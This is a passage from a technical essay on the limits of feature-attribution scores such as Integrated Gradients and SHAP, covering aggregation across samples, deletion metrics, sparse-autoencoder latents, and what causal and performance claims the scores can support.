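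This supports comparing one feature's scores across samples, but the data had no interactions, which makes the comparison easier. A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

In the second experiment, ten of the 20 features affected the outcome. For every sample, Koenen and Wright checked whether those ten had the largest absolute scores. IG with a mean baseline did markedly worse than plain gradients, which separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly for linear effects. This is probably because IG with any fixed baseline gives a feature a score of zero when it equals its baseline value. With a mean baseline, an important feature that equals its mean can therefore rank below an irrelevant one that gets a small nonzero score from the network's errors. A feature with a low score on one sample may still be important to the model.

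Averaging absolute scores over the dataset, a common practice with SHAP, avoids that problem but removes the direction of each feature's effect. In an example from *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a feature enters the output as a large multiple of its square and takes positive and negative values equally often. Its average absolute SHAP value can be the highest of all the features, although the best straight-line summary of its effect is flat. Such averages also describe the model's predictions rather than the real outcomes, as the paper stresses, so a feature can be highly important to a model that predicts badly.

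Combining a word's scores across samples is also difficult because some words occur far more often than others. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that sums favour frequent words and averages favour rare ones. Suppose "the" occurs 10,000 times with an absolute score of 0.01 each time from noise, "refund" occurs 50 times with a score of 0.5 each time, and a misspelt name occurs once with a score of 0.9. The sums are 100, 25 and 0.9, so "the" ranks first by sum, while the misspelt name ranks first by average. Neither ranking puts "refund" first, although an analyst would most likely want to see that word. Mor and colleagues use a statistical model to discount noise, and judge the selected words by deleting them and measuring the drop in the class probability.

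A function can depend on a feature whose average absolute score is exactly zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that depends on both of its features on ring-shaped data, yet one feature's SHAP values are zero at every data point. SHAP also evaluates the function off the ring, and the values there can be chosen to hide the dependence. They prove that shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores fixes this, so that a small average SHAP value justifies dropping the feature. Their theorem doesn't cover IG, which can also assign zeros throughout a dataset, as in the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example.

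There is also a theoretical limit on making single-sample and dataset scores agree. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, start from a value function, which assigns a number to every subset of features, such as how well the subset predicts the outcome. They ask for three things:

- The value of a subset on the whole dataset is the average of its values on single samples.
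- The importance of a feature on the whole dataset is the average of its importances on single samples.
- Importance satisfies a set of properties that single out one formula, marginal contribution importance (MCI). This is the largest gain from adding the feature to any subset of the others.

The three cannot all hold, because the largest average gain can differ from the average of the largest gains. Suppose sample A needs only one of two features (a logical OR) and sample B needs both (a logical AND). On A, adding the first feature gains 1 if the second is absent and 0 if it is present. On B, it gains 0 if the second is absent and 1 if it is present. The largest gain is 1 on each sample, so the average importance is 1. But if we average the value functions first, both gains are 1/2, so the importance is 1/2.

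The theorem depends on MCI's use of the maximum. Shapley values average the gains instead, and give 1/2 both ways in this example. Signed IG scores can also be averaged without contradiction, because the average scores sum to the average change in output. Harel and colleagues prove a second result that matters more for claims about performance. It concerns the plausible requirement that, when a model predicts perfectly, a feature's importance in the model should match its importance in the data. SHAP's properties are compatible with this requirement only if every subset of features has value zero in the data. The conflict comes from collinear features, since a perfect model can ignore one of two columns that carry the same information.

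### Integrated Gradient Correlation

A dataset-level score can include the correct answers by design. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, combine IG scores with the true outcomes $y$:

$$\mathrm{IGC}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_j(x)\,(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_y}$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average outcome, and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and outcomes. A feature scores high if its IG scores tend to be large when the true outcome is large.

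The scores sum to the correlation between predictions and outcomes. By completeness, the IG scores on each sample sum to $F(x) - c$, where $c$ is the baseline output. Adding up the formula over all features therefore gives

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IGC}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x) - c)(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_y}$$

The constant $c$ drops out because $y - \mu_y$ averages to zero, leaving the correlation. This step fails if each sample has its own baseline prompt, because $c$ then varies and may correlate with the outcome.

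Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true outcome is $x_1$, but the model predicts $x_1 + x_2$. With a zero baseline, both features have an average absolute IG score of 1. Integrated Gradient Correlation separates the useful feature from the noise, giving $x_1$ a score of 0.71 and $x_2$ a score of 0. But the score of 0 doesn't measure the effect of removing $x_2$, which would raise the correlation between the prediction and the outcome from 0.71 to 1.

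An input with a negative score can also improve a model's predictions. Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of a picture from brain scans of the person viewing it, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the true contrast. The first visual area, V1, had a strongly positive score, while V2 and V3 had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that V2 and V3 correct an overestimate from V1. A small example shows that such a correction is possible. Let $x_1 = 2y + n$ and $x_2 = y + n$, where $y$ and $n$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly, with a score of 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ lowers the correlation with $y$ from 1 to 0.89.

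The method suits inputs whose positions have a fixed meaning, such as brain areas. Lelièvre and Chen say it would not suit pictures of cats, because a cat can appear anywhere. Comparisons between groups also have the weaknesses of correlation, which depends on how much the outcomes vary as well as on the model's accuracy. Suppose the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1 in two groups and is unrelated to the outcome. The model is equally accurate in both, but the correlation is 0.89 if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 and 0.45 if they have a standard deviation of 0.5.

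### Deletion scores have different limits

Researchers also use deletion tests to give attributions a grade, and then compare the grades of different models. The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It deletes a sample's $N$ features one after another in order of their scores, and averages the drop in output over all the steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[F(x) - F(x \text{ without the first } k \text{ features})\big]$$

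When the highest-scoring features go first, researchers call the result comprehensiveness, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more faithful attribution.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the highest possible AOPC, the average drop in output as features are deleted, depends on the model. They take two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both outputs are 1, and the weights are perfectly faithful scores. Deleting features one by one, from the largest weight down, produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model, for an average of 0.75. In the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.90. The second average is higher only because the second model relies on fewer features.

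Interactions between features also affect the highest score an attribution can reach. For a model made of logical ORs, the best comprehensiveness any ordering of features could reach was 0.6, compared with 0.925 when the ORs were replaced with ANDs. For language models tested on short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the average limit for the first but poor for the second. The limit also varies between inputs to the same model, so scores from different samples aren't directly comparable either.

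Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared AOPC across models, and they question those studies' conclusions. They propose rescaling each value so that the worst possible ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1. Finding these limits exactly requires trying every ordering, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, they use a search that keeps the most promising orderings at each step.

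They applied this rescaling to twelve models and eight attribution methods, including IG. It often changed which model scored higher. On news articles, the rank correlation between the models' comprehensiveness before and after rescaling was only 0.25. Rescaling had much less effect on comparisons of attribution methods within one model, where the rank correlations were at least 0.81 on every dataset. Some differences between models remained after rescaling. With the best attribution method, rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.75 for one film-review model and 0.44 for another.

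Rescaling makes it possible to compare how well the attributions order features for deletion. The grade still doesn't measure the model's performance, because it is calculated only from the model's output. A model that gets every review wrong could still have attributions with a perfect grade.

### Intervening in both groups

To find out whether a latent helps more on film reviews than on restaurant reviews, one can change it in both groups and measure the change in accuracy or loss. The effect in one group may not carry over to the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) removed the same active SAE latents in many contexts, compared the resulting changes in the logits, and found that few latents push the output in one consistent direction. Latents tied to fixed information, such as factual attributes, had more structured effects than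 latents involved in operations that depend on context.

The groups must be defined by something other than whether the model was right, because an intervention can only lower accuracy or leave it at 100% among correct predictions, and can only raise it or leave it at zero among wrong ones. If the groups were split by correctness, every latent that influences the answers would seem helpful in the first group or harmful in the second.

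The analyst also needs to choose the replacement value carefully. Suppose a latent is always 10 on film reviews and always 0 on restaurant reviews. Replacing it with each group's own mean leaves its value unchanged, while replacing it with the overall mean changes its value in both groups. The first choice tests whether variation within a group matters, and the second also tests the difference between the groups. The analyst can use either rule but should apply the same one to both groups.

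Removing a feature can change the loss without changing accuracy, so it helps to report both. In the logistic model with a true label of 1, removing $x_1$ when $x_2 = -1.9$ makes a correct prediction wrong and raises the loss from 0.64 to 2.04. When $x_2 = 4$, the prediction stays correct and the loss rises by only 0.016.

Suppose each group has 100 reviews. Removing the latent makes 20 correct predictions wrong among the film reviews and 5 among the restaurant reviews, and corrects no wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 20 and 5 percentage points. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is evidence that, under this replacement, the model's accuracy depends more on this latent for film reviews than for restaurant reviews. The difference would still be evidence of this even if the latent's average IG score were higher on restaurant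 reviews.

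## Descriptive claims the scores can support

A descriptive claim is about how IG divides a change in output among the features, for a given sample and baseline. For example, IG might give latent 17 a score of 0.4 when the logit difference on a film review rises by 1.2 from the baseline. Anyone with the model, the SAE and the settings can check the claim by recomputing the score. An intervention can't refute the claim, because the score would still be 0.4 even if setting latent 17 to zero left the output unchanged.

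Descriptive claims are therefore easy to defend, but people usually want to claim more. The table sorts claims by the evidence they need, using latent 17 in a model that evaluates reviews as an example. The numbers are made up. Every claim above the causal row is descriptive.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Acceptable sentence | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of one output | The scores, the settings and a small completeness gap | "From a zero baseline, IG assigns latent 17 0.4 of the 1.2 rise in the logit difference on this review." | "Latent 17 causes a third of the model's verdict." |
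| Ordering within one sample | A ranking that holds when the number of steps doubles | "Latent 17 has the highest score on this review, so we patched it first." | "Latent 17 matters most to this verdict." |
| Frequency in the top $k$ | One fixed procedure and a stated set of samples | "Latent 17 is in the top 10 on 83 of 100 film reviews." | "The model relies on latent 17 for film reviews." |
| Comparison of average scores | The same metric and baseline in both groups, and the spread in each | "With the same metric and a zero baseline, latent 17 averages 0.4 on film reviews and 0.1 on restaurant reviews." | "Latent 17 is four times as influential on film reviews." |
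| Causal | An intervention on the latent | "Setting latent 17 to zero lowers the logit difference by 0.25 on average over 100 film reviews." | "Latent 17 is the model's mechanism for sentiment." |
| Performance | An intervention and the correct labels, in both groups | "Setting latent 17 to zero lowers accuracy by 20 points on film reviews and 5 on restaurant reviews." | "Latent 17 scores higher on film reviews, so the model is better at them." |

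Ranking features within one sample avoids the problems of comparing samples, because every score has the same metric, baseline and path. But the ranking can still differ from a ranking by removal effect. For $F = x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$, with a baseline of zero and every feature at 1, $x_3$ has the highest IG score (0.6, compared with 0.5 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$) but the smallest removal effect (0.6, compared with 1 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$).

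Someone who patches only that feature will miss the two that matter more, so a shortlist should be longer than the number of features the analyst hopes to find. For example, a list of the ten GPT-2 heads with the highest single-gradient scores on the indirect-object task would have left out L4H11, which ranked 27th by score but seventh by effect.

How often a latent appears in the top $k$ can be uninformative if $k$ is too large. Suppose an SAE keeps 64 latents active on each token, and an analyst lists the 50 with the largest absolute scores. With a zero baseline, inactive latents score zero, so the list normally contains 50 of the 64 active ones. A latent that is active on every token but ranks at random among the active latents would appear about 78% of the time. The analyst should therefore choose a much smaller $k$ and also report how often the latent is active.

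Average attribution scores should come with a measure of spread. An average of 0.4 over 100 film reviews could come from scores of about 0.4 in nearly every review, or from a score of 40 in one review and zero in the rest. Even when the spread is small, a score four times as high doesn't necessarily mean an effect four times as large, and converting the scores to attribution shares doesn't change this.

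Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims in a similar way in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation: association (what goes with what), intervention (the effect of changing something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened on this particular input). Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. For example, patching can show that changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the result holds for new kinds of prompt, or that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other components might have the same effect.

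In their pilot study of published claims, Joshi and colleagues put SAE attribution on the lowest rung, alongside linear probes. This is slightly too low for IG, because gradients, unlike probes, measure the effects of tiny changes. But the practical advice is sound. Claiming that a feature matters in general requires the average effect of removing it over a stated set of inputs, which a score on one input doesn't provide.

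### What to report

Two analysts can give different scores for the same latent and both be right, if their settings differ. A note that lets readers reproduce the scores can be short. For example:

> We attributed the logit difference between "positive" and "negative". For the baseline, we set all layer 6 latents to zero and kept the SAE error at its observed value. We moved all latents at all token positions together along a straight line, in 64 midpoint steps. The scores summed to within 0.8% of the change in the metric on the median review and within 2.1% on the worst. We added signed scores over tokens and report the mean and standard deviation over 100 reviews.

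This note covers the metric, the baseline, the path and the features that vary together. It also gives the number of steps, the completeness gap, the treatment of the SAE error, the method for combining scores across tokens and the variation across samples.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers much of this. They also recommend that authors state whether they clipped, normalized or thresholded the scores before displaying them, and report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Authors should also run a randomization test, such as replacing the model's weights with random numbers and recomputing the scores. If the scores barely change, they can't describe what the model learned.

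The checklist is meant for input features and has no item for the SAE error, yet the treatment of the error can change a latent's score completely. For example, the earlier activation $a = (3,1)$ consists of one latent of strength 2.5 along $(1,0)$ and an error of $(0.5, 1)$. The output is $G(a) = a_1a_2$, and the latent's baseline is zero.

| Treatment of the error | Latent's score | Error's score | Change in output |
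|---|---|---|---|
| It moves from zero together with the latent | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 |
| It stays at its observed value | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |
| The analyst leaves it out | 0 | – | 0 |

The slope in the latent equals $a_2$, which comes entirely from the error. It averages 1/2 when the error moves, stays at 1 when the error is fixed, and is 0 without the error. The scores satisfy completeness in every row, so a reader can't infer from a small completeness gap which treatment the analyst chose.

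Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the scores as the one correct attribution. This is right for descriptive claims, but stating the baseline doesn't make a feature's score match the effect of removing that feature.

When two attribution methods appear to conflict, the analyst first checks that both score the same output and the same units, then compares their baselines and measures the numerical error in each. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Two analysts using IG can settle most disputes this way, because identical settings should give identical scores up to numerical error.

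### Checking that a ranking has converged

The completeness gap can be small while individual scores are still wrong, so a study that reports a ranking should also test whether the ranking is stable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did both when they ranked SAE latents in nine language models. In their IG ranking, the metric is the model's loss, and the path is a straight line from all latents at zero to their observed values. They used this procedure:

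1. Compute the scores with 16 intervals, taking the gradient at the midpoint of each.
2. Check that the scores sum to within 1% of the change in loss.
3. Double the number of intervals and check that at least 48 of the top 50 latents are still in the top 50.
4. If either check fails, keep doubling, up to 128 intervals.

Of 92 runs, 13 never passed both checks, and Delisle and Tan marked the two results this affected.

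They also disclose that their convergence check and published ranking combined scores differently. A latent has a score on every token, so ranking latents requires combining each latent's scores into one number. The convergence check took the absolute value of the signed sum over tokens, in which positive and negative scores cancel, while the published ranking summed the absolute scores.

Changing the number of integration steps can reverse a ranking by absolute sums without affecting a ranking by signed sums. Suppose latent P scores 0.3 on each of two tokens at any number of steps, while latent Q scores 0.5 and −0.5 at 16 steps but 0.2 and −0.2 at 32. The signed sums are 0.6 for P and 0 for Q in both cases, so the total doesn't change and P stays first. By absolute sums, Q leads 1.0 to 0.6 at 16 steps, but P leads 0.6 to 0.4 at 32. If the published ranking uses absolute sums, a check on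 signed sums would miss the reversal.

Delisle and Tan repeated the check on GPT-2 with the absolute sums. All of the top 50 stayed in the top 50 for the standard SAE, and 49 did for a modified SAE, so the inconsistency probably did little harm on GPT-2. They don't report the same test for the other eight models.

Numerical error is a small concern here compared with the SAE itself. The check allows numerical error to change at most two of the top 50 latents. But when Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 with different random seeds, only 7% of the top 50 latents by IG had a close match in another SAE (a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's).

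The cause is a small number of extremely large activations, which put 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along a single direction. An SAE can build that direction from many different sets of latents, and different training runs learn different sets. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction, the share with a close match rose to 82%.

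Measuring importance by ablation has the same problem. When GPT-2 latents were ranked by the effect of setting each one to zero, only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in another SAE. A researcher can therefore measure a latent's effect accurately and still find no similar latent after retraining the SAE. When the ranking for an existing SAE excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, the share with a close match rose to 77.5%.

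The sentence "latent 17 is in the top 10 on 83 of 100 film reviews" is a claim about one SAE. To present the latent as something the model itself uses, the analyst should also check that similar latents appear in SAEs trained with other seeds.

### Shortlisting and then testing: SHIFT

In a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), Marks and colleagues use IG scores to choose what to test. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy in the worst of the four groups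 was 24.4%.

To find the latents responsible, they attributed the classifier's loss on the training biographies to each latent, using a baseline of zero. They added each latent's scores over tokens, averaged the sums over biographies and kept the latents whose averages were large in absolute value, which gave a circuit of 67. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

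The scores could not have replaced the judgement about which latents to keep. Gender and profession always go together in the training data, so a latent for female-associated language and a latent for nursing can both reduce the loss. Someone who kept the latents that scored as most helpful might well have kept the ones for female-associated language.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
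|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ablation is the evidence for the causal claim that removing these 55 latents together makes the classifier depend much less on gender. It doesn't measure each latent's separate effect, and it doesn't test the sizes of the scores, which were used only to make the shortlist.

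A shortlist can also miss relevant latents. Averaging signed scores hides a latent that helps on some biographies and hurts on others, and any latent that IG scores at zero is left out. The omissions probably mattered little here, because the edited classifier matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignored gender.

It is harder to tell how much IG contributed, because none of these comparisons replaces it with another way of making the shortlist. Human judgement clearly helped, since the latents chosen by hand gave better worst-group accuracy than the 55 chosen with labels that SHIFT never used.

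### The objection that descriptive scores are useless

Even if the causal claim rests on the ablation, the scores are worth computing, mainly because they require far fewer runs. Ablating the latents of a single SAE in this experiment one at a time would take 32,768 runs per biography, whereas IG needs about ten, and 67 latents are few enough for a person to read about.

This defence works only where the right candidates score highly. Single-gradient scores ranked components reasonably well in several language models but were almost uncorrelated with patching effects in one robot controller. An analyst working with an unfamiliar model should first patch a random sample of components to see how well the scores correlate with patching effects.

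Scepticism about attribution scores is more justified when nobody tests them afterwards. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave attributions to people who were making decisions with the help of a model. The attributions were of marginal use and sometimes led to worse decisions. This is a good reason not to present scores as a finished explanation. It is a much weaker objection to using scores to plan an experiment, because the experiment can expose a bad candidate.

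### The objection that readers will take the scores causally

In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-specialists, some participants assumed that feature attribution was causal, and some treated the features as independent. Participants were also likely to use the scores to decide which features to act on first. A few suggested showing only the ranking, with the scores available on request, which would hide the misleading sizes but keep the ordering that people act on.

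Specialists make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers contain claims of the form "increasing this feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score". Such claims can be wrong even for a linear model. In the earlier example $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, the first feature has a value of 2 and a score of 6, but raising it by one unit raises the output by 3.

The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that strong wording is common in interpretability research. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with what its method could establish. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. The figure fell to 47% when they excused claims that were too strong only because of conventional phrases, such as "the circuit".

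These percentages are rough. Language models did most of the annotation, and their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The study also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. It measures what a reader could infer from the wording, which may differ from what readers conclude. Most of the gaps were one rung wide, and these typically came from papers that included interventions but overstated the results, so running an ablation doesn't prevent overclaiming.

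The objection is partly right, and careful wording in a methods section won't help someone who looks only at the chart. A more reliable remedy is to print the measured effect of removing each feature the text discusses beside its score. For latent 17, the chart would show an average score of 0.4 next to an average effect of 0.25. For ten latents and 100 reviews, this takes about 1,000 extra model runs, none requiring gradients.
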